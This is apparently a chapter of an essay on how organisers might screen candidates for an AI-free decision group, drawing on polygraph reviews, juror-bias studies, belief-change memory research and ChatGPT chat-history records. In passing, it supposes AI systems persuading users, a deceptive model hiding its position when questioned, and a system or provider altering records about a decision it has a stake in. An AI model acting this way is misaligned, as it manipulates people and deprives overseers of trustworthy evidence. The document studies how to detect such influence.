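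Experience with AI mainly teaches people about faults they can discover. A user who looks up an invented reference will learn to check the next one, but may never find out that the assistant left out an important paper. Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased as they gained experience with a biased algorithm. Requarth mentions a study in which people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but worse at judging how well they had done. Knowing about AI is different from having used it for years, though, so the study doesn't settle whether long use has the same effect. Maynard suggests that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, but he calls this speculation.

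Heavy users probably learn more if they often find out whether the AI was right. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes, and a doctor may find out from a later test. A policy adviser who asks an AI system which risks deserve attention may never find out. Two candidates with the same hours of use could therefore have learned very different things. Someone who tests AI systems for a living may have used them more than almost anyone else, but to look for failures that ordinary users never see. If the organisers turned away every heavy user, they would exclude this tester, who might be the only member able to tell the others how such systems go wrong.

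## What interviews, background checks and lie detectors can find

To tell that tester apart from a heavy user whose judgement has drifted, the organisers would probably start with methods that governments and courts already use. A background check compares a candidate's account of their life with records and other people's memories. A lie detector looks for bodily signs that a person is hiding something. An interview brings out whatever the candidate knows about themselves and is willing to tell.

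Of the people the organisers want to keep out, only recruited members have anything to hide. Persuaded and shaped members can answer every question truthfully, pass every check and join the group with their judgement still biased.

### What a background check can settle

Background checks work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a candidate has ever worked for a company that sells network defence, owns shares in it, or spent 2023 at the university on their CV. An investigator can ask the company, check the share register and ring the university. A lie about any of these should worry the organisers more than the fact it conceals. They would have listened to an honest account of eighteen months at the company, and a candidate who leaves those months out presumably has a reason to hide them.

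The checks are weaker against someone who has only made a promise. Most of the known Americans who began spying in 1990 or later took no payment, so checking their bank accounts would have revealed little. A clean record also goes out of date. The FBI cleared Ana Montes four years before Cuban intelligence approached her. Many candidates in a pool of engineers and officials will know someone at an AI company without having agreed to help it, so such a contact gives the investigator a reason to ask more questions but proves very little.

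If an AI assistant had talked a candidate into a conclusion one evening, the investigator's file would not mention it. The file would contain an accurate CV, sound finances and warm references.

### The American review of the polygraph

The polygraph, the best-known lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from changes in these responses whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is a scientific committee's review of the evidence on how well this works, especially for screening staff who handle secrets.

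The committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes. It concluded that tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly, in people who have not trained to defeat them. Some errors occur because fear and anxiety can produce the same responses as lying, so an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may fail.

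The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data on polygraph tests. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The Council thought that accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower.

Screening is even harder, because there is no particular incident to ask about. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but the answer to "Have you ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person?" depends on what counts, and an honest employee may feel that they are lying when they say no. Screening job applicants also requires guessing their future behaviour from their past behaviour.

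The organisers of an AI-free group could ask, "Have you promised anyone that you will support a particular conclusion?" But someone who has privately decided to protect an AI system, without making a promise to anyone, could truthfully say no.

The committee considered an example in which an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail. If it sets the test so that only 39 innocent people fail, it catches only 2 spies. The figures also depend on no spy trying to defeat the test, a condition stated in the National Academies' shorter account of the example, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002).

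The committee advised federal agencies not to rely on the polygraph to screen their staff. It accepted that the tests might deter some spies and prompt others to confess, because people believe the polygraph works. But it warned that too much faith in the tests could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

Congress required the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to take the review into account when revising its polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options for Congress ranging from expanding the programme to ending polygraph screening.

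### Bayes' rule and the pool of 1,000

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an estimate. The starting odds that a person has the property the test looks for come from the base rate, the share of the pool that has the property. We multiply those odds by how many times more often the test flags people who have the property than people who don't. The result is the odds that a person the test has flagged has the property.

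In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, 5 are recruited and 200 persuaded. Suppose a lie detector flags 80 per cent of the people who are hiding something and 16 per cent of those who aren't, as the more sensitive test did in the committee's example. It flags 4 of the 5 recruited candidates and about 159 of the other 995, so about 1 in 41 of the people it flags is recruited.

Persuaded candidates have nothing to hide, so the test flags 16 per cent of them, the same rate as for other honest people. A flag therefore doesn't change the odds that a candidate has been persuaded. In a pool of 1,000 with nobody recruited, the test would flag 160 people, and 32 of them would be persuaded, which is 20 per cent, the same as the base rate.

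False alarms are a smaller problem for the organisers than for an employer. An agency whose test flags 1,606 employees has to investigate them all or treat loyal people unfairly. The organisers need only 12 members, so they can drop everyone who fails without accusing anybody. The table shows what happens if they then draw the 12 by lot from the candidates who pass.

| Test | Recruited candidates flagged | Other candidates flagged | Chance of at least one recruited member | Persuaded members expected |
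|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 6% | 2.4 |
| Sensitive | 4 of 5 | 159 of 995 | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| Strict | 1 of 5 | 4 of 995 | 5% | 2.4 |

The sensitive test, which would be intolerable for a workforce, cuts the risk of a recruited member by about three quarters. This is a better case for lie detection than the committee's conclusion might suggest, but it assumes the test is more accurate than the committee believed. If the recruited candidates had prepared for the test and it caught only 40 per cent of them, the risk would be about 4 in 100. An interested party that had placed someone in the pool would have good reason to prepare them.

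Polygraph screening could also exclude honest members of stigmatised groups more often than other honest candidates. The committee cited evidence that people in these groups may respond to a polygraph much as liars do, even when they are telling the truth. If so, the 12 members would have less varied backgrounds than the candidate pool.

No setting of the lie detector changes the number of persuaded members, because the test looks for something they don't have.

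### Asking people whether they can be fair

Persuaded candidates should be easier to find by interview, since most will state their opinion if asked. But the organisers can't reject people for an opinion without assuming the answer to the group's question. They need to know whether the candidate can set the opinion aside and judge the evidence. American courts ask much the same question of possible jurors who have seen news about the case before the trial, known as pretrial publicity.

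Pretrial publicity affects jurors. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a statistical summary of 98 measured effects, found that coverage hostile to the defendant made people more inclined to see the defendant as guilty, while favourable coverage made them less inclined. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime and with whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. The influence can last for days. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), students watched a murder trial about nine days after reading news articles, and those who had read about the case were more likely to convict.

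When a possible juror has seen such coverage, a judge will usually ask whether they can be fair and impartial. Lawyers call this the magic question, because a juror who says yes will probably stay. Robertson, Yokum and Palmer (2019), in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, tested whether jurors can answer this question accurately. Half of their mock jurors read an article that was very negative about the defendant in a medical malpractice case and would not have been allowed as evidence in court. The other half read something irrelevant. Everyone then answered questions about whether they could be impartial, taken from US Supreme Court guidance. They then watched a 32-minute video of the trial, with experts for both sides, and decided individually whether the defendant had been negligent. Those who found negligence also set damages for pain and suffering.

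The hostile article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher damages. Yet the vast majority of the mock jurors said they could be impartial, and those who read the hostile article were no more likely to admit bias than those who read the irrelevant one. Admitting bias did not predict a juror's verdict either. When the researchers removed everyone who had admitted bias, the hostile article still raised damages dramatically.

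The question was directly about bias, and the people who answered were mostly trying to be honest, but they gave the same answers whether or not anyone had biased them. By Bayes' rule, the question was therefore no better at identifying biased jurors than a lie detector would be at identifying persuaded candidates.

Other research on juries also suggests that people judge their own fairness poorly. The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, describes a 1975 experiment in which people who had read hostile coverage and said they could be fair still convicted more often than people who had read none. Gordon's *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias* calls jurors' statements about their own fairness largely inaccurate. *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire* (Campbell, Salerno and colleagues, 2020) found that jurors were largely unaware of how bias affects their decisions.

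Robertson and colleagues explain the failure by noting that, to correct for an influence, people have to notice it, want to remove it, know which way and how far it pushed them, and be able to adjust. Shaped candidates would probably not notice the influence. Persuaded candidates may remember the conversation but see no reason to correct for it, because they think its conclusion is true. Even people who suspect they are biased may deny it, since most people would like to be thought fair.

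The comparison with jurors is imperfect. The mock jurors had recently read one article, and the experimenters' questions drew attention to it. A candidate may have had hundreds of conversations over several years and have no idea which ones to discount. Courts also tell jurors to disregard all publicity, but much of what a candidate learned from an AI system may be true and useful. On the other hand, someone who believes in the purpose of an AI-free group might examine themselves more carefully than a paid volunteer. Robertson and colleagues accept that real jurors could be better at this than mock jurors, although real jurors could also be keener to appear fair.

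People are generally better at seeing bias in others, so the researchers also asked whether *other* jurors who had read the same article would be biased. Participants readily agreed that others would be but insisted that they would not. But those who had read the irrelevant article were also quicker to suspect others than themselves, and the researchers could not confirm that asking about others identified biased people any better. If an interviewer asked engineers whether a colleague with the same AI habits might be biased, nearly all of them might say yes.

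The researchers suggest that courts might exclude anyone who has seen the prejudicial story. That is practical when few jurors have seen it. But in a country where a quarter or half of adults use AI every day, organisers who excluded AI users would lose much of the pool.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

An interviewer could ask what the candidate thought about AI and network defence three years ago and what changed their mind, without using the word "bias". Comparing the old opinion with the new one would at least show the interviewer what to investigate further.

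But people who change their minds tend to remember their old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. The psychologists Bem and McConnell reported this in 1970. Three years later, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on bussing, the policy of sending children to schools in other districts to integrate the schools racially. The students then discussed it in small groups whose members agreed with each other, apart from one person who was working for the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. Many students moved towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original view, their answers were closer to what they now thought than to what they had first said.

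These studies were about attitudes, which include how people feel about a subject. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs about facts. At the start of a semester, American psychology students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 students with firm views read a text of about 1,900 words on the research, which argued either for or against what they believed. They rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to reproduce their answer from the start of the semester on a new one.

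The researchers arranged the nine-point scale so that 1 stood for complete confidence in the student's original view and 5 for being unsure.

| Text that students read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with them | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Disagreed with them | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |

Students who read the opposing text changed their belief by 1.79 points but remembered only about a quarter of that change, 0.44 points. In a second experiment with 117 students, the change was 1.74 points and the remembered change was again 0.44. Students who remembered the text well were no better at remembering their earlier belief.

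Some of the error is probably noise. The researchers chose students who had given strong answers, and people who give strong answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. That may be why even the students who read an agreeable text drifted by 0.42 points. Comparing the two groups removes most of this effect. After reading, the students who had read opposing arguments were 1.54 points further from their original view than the others, and their memories of that view were 1.10 points less accurate. The text therefore shifted their memory of their old view about 70% as far as it shifted the view itself.

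These were young people, most of whom had no children and no great commitment to the subject. An official who had argued publicly against AI network defence for ten years would surely remember doing so. But few candidates will have a history like that on a technical question, and people tend to forget mild opinions they held three years ago.

According to a theory that Wolfe and Williams take from the psychologist Michael Ross, people usually reconstruct an old opinion from their current one rather than retrieve it from memory. They ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed, and if they see no reason for a change, they conclude that they always thought so. This would make gradual shaping especially hard to detect in an interview, because a person whose view drifted over five years would have no memory of changing their mind.

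People may also remember a fact and forget where they got it. *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making* (Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 studies of how well people understand their own thinking. In some of them, people who had just used a search engine overestimated how much they knew, apparently mistaking what their devices could find for their own knowledge. In another, pairs of students watched slightly different versions of a film, and some added their partner's details to their own accounts. Similarly, a candidate could tell an interviewer that she read something in a government report when an AI assistant had told her it was there.

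### Questions that might work better

Trial consultants have the same problem, and *Wording of Questions about Prospective Jurors’ Biases* (The Jury Expert, 2015) calls for more experiments on which questions uncover bias, since intuition and courtroom experience are not enough. Researchers have tested asking people about their general attitudes instead of asking whether they can be fair. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) describes a questionnaire that measures, among other things, how ready someone is to convict and how much they trust the legal system. Its scores accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in mock jurors' verdicts before they deliberated, and 15.1 per cent afterwards.

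That is much better than the magic question, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A similar questionnaire for an AI-free group might ask how often computer systems fail in ways their makers did not foresee, or whether officials usually get back powers they have given away. The answers would help the organisers predict how a candidate will vote, but would not show whether the candidate's attitudes came from an AI system, a career in engineering or their parents. The questionnaire might therefore be more useful for choosing members who differ from each other than for finding contaminated ones.

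The organisers could also ask for reasons and sources. If a candidate says that AI systems stop most attacks on networks, the interviewer can ask how she knows and read the document she cites to see whether it supports the claim. Like a background check, this works because the interviewer can compare what the candidate says with a document. These questions can also reveal that a candidate's only support for a view is an argument from an AI system.

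Judging candidates by how well they explain themselves is riskier. Hynie and colleagues undertook their review because officials deciding refugee claims often treat a poor explanation as a sign of lying, for instance when someone can't say why they left out a detail at an earlier interview. The studies they reviewed suggest that honest people often can't explain such things, and that the explanations they do give tend to come from their theories about how minds work. An interviewer who marked candidates down for vague answers would repeat the officials' mistake, and could even favour contaminated candidates. Someone who spent last month discussing network defence with an AI system will have facts and references ready, while someone who learned the subject properly twenty years ago may remember the conclusions but not the textbooks.

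The organisers could test a candidate's memory for sources directly. In *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, Ruva and McEvoy had mock jurors read news articles, watch a murder trial five days later, and then say which information had come from the articles and which from the trial. The organisers could do the same with two briefings a week apart. If a candidate confused what she had learned in each briefing, the interviewer would have reason to distrust her account of where her older beliefs came from. Answering correctly would make that account only a little more credible, since several studies in the review by Hynie and colleagues found that people who judge themselves accurately at one task may not do so at another.

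Interviewers can also test how candidates handle new evidence. In experiments that Curley and colleagues describe, jurors began to favour a verdict before they had heard all the evidence, then interpreted the rest to fit it. Hostile publicity inclined them towards the prosecution from the start. In another of the studies, earlier bias affected jurors when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it clearly favoured the prosecution. So the organisers should learn most from ambiguous material, such as a report on an AI system that stopped an attack but locked hospital staff out of their computers for two hours. If one candidate sees the outcome as a success and another sees it as a warning, the interviewer has learned which way each leans, even if neither could have described that leaning.

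A lean is still not proof of contamination, because people also distort evidence to fit opinions they formed honestly. Whether a candidate can correct for her lean matters more. To test this, the organisers could write two short reports, one for handing over network defence and one against, and put the same statistical mistake in both. A candidate who finds the mistake only in the report she disagrees with is checking that report more carefully because she dislikes its conclusion. The organisers could score the test without knowing the right answer to the group's question, because they would know where the mistakes are. No experiments support this suggestion yet, and the test would probably flag many people who have never used AI, since people often read evidence they agree with carelessly. It could also miss a shaped candidate who gives too much weight to speed and too little to control,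 because she could find both mistakes without changing those weights.

The simplest test of response to counter-evidence is to show candidates a good argument against their view and see whether they change their minds. The result is hard to interpret, because a candidate who doesn't may be stubborn or may have found a flaw in the argument years ago, and one who does may be open-minded or easily persuaded by any fluent speaker, including the next AI system. If the argument is about the group's own question, the test could also change a candidate's view just before sealing. Wolfe and Williams changed their students' beliefs with a single one-sided text, and most of the students did not realise how much their beliefs had changed. It would therefore be safer to run the test on an unrelated subject.

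## What a record of past AI use can show

A candidate who has forgotten what an AI assistant told her three years ago may still have the conversation in her account. An exposure history would gather such records, so the organisers could check what she says about her beliefs without relying only on her memory. They would still have to work out whether the AI had changed her mind, which the history alone can't settle.

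### What a useful history would contain

The history should give each system's version as well as its maker, because versions can behave very differently, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did when researchers told them to promote conspiracy theories.

Total hours of AI use matter less than hours spent on the group's question. A programmer who has used AI for 2,000 hours to write code may have less relevant exposure than an official who has spent ten hours asking it whether AI should defend government networks. The dates of use also help, since an AI system can't have caused an opinion that the official published before using it.

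Only the conversations show who first suggested a conclusion, or whether the candidate asked for evidence against it. The organisers would also need her settings, because some systems have a memory feature that carries details from one conversation into the next. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers.

Finally, the history should cover AI-written material that other people sent her, such as a colleague's memo. This is the hardest part to compile, because the colleague may never have mentioned using AI.

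Much of this was available for ChatGPT in 2026. Users could download an archive of their conversations, with dates, account information and details of the model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected these archives from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The archives contained 202,590 conversations, the earliest from December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained their histories through the right of access in European data protection law.

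An archive contains only what the user has kept. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats stay in an account until the user deletes them or an employer's retention policy removes them. OpenAI then schedules deleted chats for erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already separated from the account. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore deleted chats.

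Temporary chats don't appear in the history unless the user saves them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. They can draw on existing memories without adding new ones, so a candidate could have a long, personalised conversation that leaves no trace in her account. A court once ordered OpenAI to retain chats during litigation with the New York Times, but organisers can hardly rely on another such order.

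### What people remember about their own use

The simplest way to compile a history of a candidate's AI use is to ask the candidate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of reported and logged use of phones, social media and other digital media, covering about 52,000 participants. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in reported use therefore accounted for only about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the differences in logged use.

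Even group averages were usually wrong. In 49 comparisons, the self-reported average came within 5 per cent of the logged one only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so organisers can't correct for the error by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Parry and colleagues note that people find it especially hard to recall frequent activities that are part of daily life. Many people use chatbots in this way. The paper also warns that logs have faults, such as counting an app running in the background as active use.

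None of those comparisons was about chatbots. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent, a study by Emily McKinley and her colleagues. They collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. In the public sample, self-reported frequency of AI use correlated only moderately with visits to AI websites. Some of the mismatch may be because the logs covered only the Chrome browser and left out phone apps.

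People report their AI use more accurately when asked about a recent, specific task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed some students to use AI for a learning task. This raised AI use by 66 percentage points in ChatGPT logs and by 61 points in the students' own reports. But the students reported using it to draft and edit text less often than the logs showed, and those uses matter most if writing with an assistant can shift a person's opinions.

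Another comparison suggests that people can estimate how much they use AI better than how they use it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) found that surveys gave a workable indication of how much people used ChatGPT, while logs added detail about how they used it. However, the study compared groups without linking each person's answers to their own logs, so the group averages could match even if nobody remembered their own use correctly.

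People may also forget that they used AI at all. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied people who are paid to answer surveys on Prolific. When asked directly, 11 per cent said they had ever used AI to help with a study. A more anonymous method, in which people said only how many statements on a list were true, gave an estimate of 14 per cent. But among 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, the logs showed that 68 per cent had used it to help with a study.

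The donors and the people surveyed were different groups, and all the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63 per cent of the people surveyed. But if the weekly users in the survey had behaved like the donors, at least 43 per cent of the whole sample would have used AI on a study. Anonymity made little difference to the answers, which suggests that forgetting may explain more of the gap than lying. Most donors had used AI on only a tiny share of their studies, and people can easily forget one use among hundreds of studies.

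| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's memory | Use of any system, at home or at work | Exact amounts, forgotten conversations, minor editing |
| Exported chats | Dates, models and full text | Deleted and temporary chats, other companies' systems |
| Provider's own records | Similar detail, without relying on the candidate's copy | Anything the provider has erased |
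| Browser history | Visits to several companies' AI websites | Phone apps, other browsers, the conversations themselves |

The organisers would learn most by using several of these sources together. A candidate who remembers using an assistant daily in 2024, but whose archive contains nothing from that year, has misremembered, used another account or deleted something.

### Who hands over their conversations

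Many people don't donate their chat histories when a study asks them to. Sehgal and colleagues' donors came from an earlier project in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27 per cent) finished the study and donated their ChatGPT history. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), about a fifth of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, shared their chats.

People can be far more willing to share their conversations with AI. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked whether they would donate the conversation to help train a public AI model. Almost 92 per cent agreed, many because they wanted to improve AI tools or support democracy. But they were donating one anonymised conversation that they had just had for a study. An exposure history covers years,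 has the candidate's name on it, and includes conversations she never expected anyone to read. Even in the Swiss study, people who could limit how researchers used their data did so.

Organisers who require a full history will therefore lose candidates, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. When Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 donors for their Prolific records too, the 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't agree. This is only slightly reassuring, because everyone in that comparison had already donated their chats, so it can't show whether people who refused at the start were different.

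A recruited member might refuse to share a record of their past AI use to hide something. But a doctor might refuse because she has discussed patients, and a civil servant may have no legal right to share what he typed into his department's assistant. Those work conversations could be the most relevant to network defence. If the organisers treated every refusal as a sign of guilt, they would turn away people with good reasons for discretion.

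The conversations would also take a long time to read. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people, or about 244 each. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would have about 244,000 conversations, and reading them at one a minute would take more than 4,000 hours. A shortlist of 40 would take about 163 hours, which a few people could manage in two weeks.

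The organisers could save time by having an AI system read the conversations, but this carries the same risk as letting one draw up the shortlist. Researchers routinely use AI systems this way. In the Prolific study, an OpenAI model judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to people's answers, and it agreed with a human reader in 88 of 100 cases. A plain keyword search for "network" or "cyber" would be cruder and would miss some relevant conversations, but the organisers could check how it worked.

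### Why exposure does not show influence

Suppose the archive contains a two-hour conversation in which an assistant argued for giving AI control of network defence, and the candidate now supports the plan. The assistant may have persuaded her. She may also have supported the plan already and asked the assistant to help her defend it, or ignored its arguments and changed her mind after an attack on her own department.

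The depression study suggests that a person's conversations may reveal little about their state of mind. The researchers tried to predict who had at least moderate symptoms of depression from the language in the conversations. Their best model scored 0.59 on the same scale as the polygraph's accuracy index, where 0.5 is guesswork. Of the people it flagged, 34 per cent had such symptoms, compared with 25 per cent of everyone in the study. The researchers could check their predictions against a questionnaire, but organisers have no such measure of whether an AI system changed someone's mind.

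They can, however, compare people with different amounts of exposure. Epidemiologists do this to estimate how many illnesses among people exposed to a chemical would not have happened without it. The formula is

(rate among exposed − rate among unexposed) / rate among exposed

Suppose 50 per cent of heavy AI users support the plan, and 40 per cent of comparable light users do. Then

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

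Among 1,000 heavy users, 500 support the plan, and 400 of them would have supported it without using AI. The other 100, a fifth of the supporters, hold the view because of their AI use. The formula doesn't identify which 100 they are. If the organisers rejected all 500, they would lose four unaffected people for each affected one and tilt the group against the plan. Some of the 100 may also have learned something true from the AI, in which case they are not contaminated.

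American courts have used the same arithmetic to decide whether a product probably caused a particular person's illness. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 decision about people who developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that if vaccinated people had more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people, the vaccine had more likely than not caused a given person's disorder. By that standard, more than 80 per cent of heavy users would have to support the plan before the organisers could say that AI probably caused a particular supporter's view.

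People disagree about whether a group figure can be used to draw conclusions about one person. *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, from the same lawyer's blog, discusses the view that we can speak only of how far exposure raised someone's risk, and replies that doctors routinely use group results to make decisions about individual patients. The organisers are in a position more like a doctor's than a court's, because they have to choose somebody and don't have to prove anything against the people they reject. If they know only that someone is a heavy user who supports the plan, 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate, which they should revise once they have read her conversations.

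### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that if heavy users had used AI as little as light users, the two groups would have held the view equally often. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because people who already like technology probably use AI more and would probably favour AI network defence anyway. If 50 per cent of heavy users would have supported the plan without ever using AI, the true effect is zero.

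The formula also counts only the net change. Suppose AI use persuaded 150 of the 1,000 heavy users to support the plan and 50 others to abandon it. There would still be 500 supporters, but 150 of them, or 30 per cent, would support it because of AI.

In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) says that one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat the excess share as the probability of causation without qualification. The excess share leaves out people who were affected by an exposure but would have ended up in the same position anyway. For example, a candidate may support the plan now because of an AI system when she would otherwise have come to support it next year. The excess share also leaves out anyone who already supported the plan but became much more certain of it because of one.

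Causes can also work together. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a model in which an effect usually needs several component causes, and the strength of one depends on how common the others are. For example, an assistant's argument about speed might persuade only people who have lived through a cyberattack. It would then have a large effect among hospital administrators who had lived through one and almost none among schoolteachers who hadn't, so an effect size measured in one population might be wrong for the organisers' pool.

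Errors in the exposure histories usually make the effect look smaller. If a fifth of each group belonged in the other because people misreported their use, support would appear to be 48 per cent among heavy users and 42 per cent among light users, and the formula would give 12.5 per cent instead of 20. Light users have had some exposure too, so their 40 per cent may already include people whom AI persuaded.

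Small samples also make the estimate less certain. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone leaves a range of about 12 to 27 per cent around the estimate of 20 per cent. With 100 in each, the range is from no effect to about 40 per cent.

### Comparing old statements with new ones

Organisers can learn more about a particular candidate by comparing what she says now with older records of her views, such as articles, committee minutes or survey answers. Her memory is a less reliable guide to her old opinions because it tends to drift towards her current ones.

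Statements made before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, are the safest evidence of a candidate's own views. But few people had written about AI network defence by then, and the youngest candidates were still at school. The organisers could instead look for a candidate's views on related matters, such as whether officials should be able to overrule automated systems. A chat archive can also help, because her first message on a subject may show what she thought before the assistant replied.

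Later statements may include material from AI. In the Prolific study, people used ChatGPT on only 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions, so most old survey answers are probably the participants' own. But 55 per cent of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied content on subjective or personal matters, such as attitudes and preferences. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it on a study, and 5 per cent of the participants accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The least reliable baselines would therefore tend to come from heavy users, whose changes of view matter most.

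If a candidate opposed automated defence in 2021 and supports it now, the organisers know only that she changed her mind. Her conversations with AI assistants in between may help show why. The strongest evidence would be a mistake she repeats, such as a figure an assistant invented for how many attacks automated systems stop, which she now gives as a reason for her view. She is unlikely to have come up with the same figure independently, but she could have read it elsewhere, so the organisers should check whether it had appeared in print. Looking for repeated mistakes also misses persuasion by accurate but selective facts.

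The organisers could also create baselines in advance by asking a large pool of people the same questions every year, in a room without devices, long before anyone knew which question a group would face. This would be slow and expensive, and people who knew their views were on record might become reluctant to change them. It would still produce better evidence than any attempt to reconstruct those views later.

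### Looking for drift towards a model's position

The organisers could also look for a pattern across many candidates. If AI use changes people's views, the users of each model should move towards the positions it tends to take. To test this, the organisers would ask each model the same questions many times, record its usual answers, and check whether its users' views have moved towards them.

In a hypothetical example, model A leans towards AI network defence, with a support score of 70 out of 100, and model B leans against it, with a score of 30.

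| Candidates | Average support before | Average support now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of model A | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Users of model B | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Light users | 50 | 54 | +4 |

All three groups became more favourable to the plan, perhaps because of a serious attack in the news. The light users show how far opinion would have moved without much AI use. Compared with them, users of A moved 3 points further towards the plan and users of B moved 3 points less, so both groups drifted towards their own model's position.

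This test works whether or not the plan is a good idea. The organisers can strengthen it by checking which subjects people discussed with the model. If users of model A also drifted towards its positions on questions they had never raised with it, something else probably explains the pattern, such as working for the kind of company that buys model A.

The test works least well against the most dangerous kinds of influence. It can't reveal a bias that every model shares, and a deceptive AI system could hide its position when the organisers questioned it. A model that mostly agrees with its users would push each of them further towards their existing opinion, so there would be no common direction to detect.

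One practical problem is that companies withdraw old models, which the organisers then can't query. Another is that most people use more than one system. Of the 408 ChatGPT users whose submissions Sehgal and colleagues examined, 76.5 per cent also used another AI service more than once a month. Even a clear result would describe the candidates as a group, not any individual, although the organisers could use it to decide which candidates' conversations to read most carefully.

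### Gaps and changes in the record

A candidate could delete relevant chats before downloading her archive, or edit the file afterwards. The organisers can prevent some editing by watching her request and download the archive, or by getting it directly from the provider with her permission, but they can't recover chats she deleted months earlier. A gap doesn't prove dishonesty, since people also delete conversations about private matters such as illness or divorce.

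The provider may have its own reasons to alter the record. If the group is deciding whether to trust the provider's AI system, the provider has a stake in the decision, and so does the system itself if it has access to the provider's files. The organisers could compare the provider's version with an older copy on the candidate's computer, if she has one.

Even a complete and accurate archive would leave out much of a person's contact with AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) examined a month of browsing by 900 American adults and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. This probably undercounts their contact with AI, because Pew couldn't see untracked work devices, apps, or pages that require a login.

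AI-written messages from other people are even harder to trace. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7 per cent of 647 participants said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. The recipients would have no record of this, though the senders might.

### What an interested party could learn from the file

Chat histories can be extremely private. Among the more intimate conversations that Character.AI users donated for *The Rise of AI Companions*, 61 per cent involved emotional distress, 18 per cent suicidal thoughts and 17.5 per cent substance use. An interested party could use such details to blackmail a candidate into working for it before the group is sealed, if it got hold of the histories that the organisers collected to screen out recruited members.

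The same file would show which arguments she found convincing, which sources she trusted and how long she usually resisted before giving in. This may be of limited use in persuading her, since tailoring an argument to the individual added less than half a point in the largest persuasion experiments, although those experiments did not use years of private conversations. An interested party could also use the files without persuading anyone, by identifying candidates who already lean toward its position and trying to get them selected.

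AI companies already hold many of these conversations, but they don't have a list of the people the organisers are considering. If 1,000 officials and engineers download their archives in the same week, a company could guess who is on that list. The organisers could spread the requests over several months, or ask many people who aren't candidates to download their archives too.

The organisers could also collect less of a candidate's record. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers on users' conversations and linked the results to survey answers without storing the conversations for the study. A provider could give the organisers a list of subjects and dates without the text, but the organisers would have to trust the provider and its classifiers. It would be safer for the candidate to search her own archive in front of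 two interviewers, on a computer with no internet connection, and show them only the conversations about the group's question. The interviewers should choose the search terms, because she could choose terms that hide something.

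## Choosing members who have used AI little
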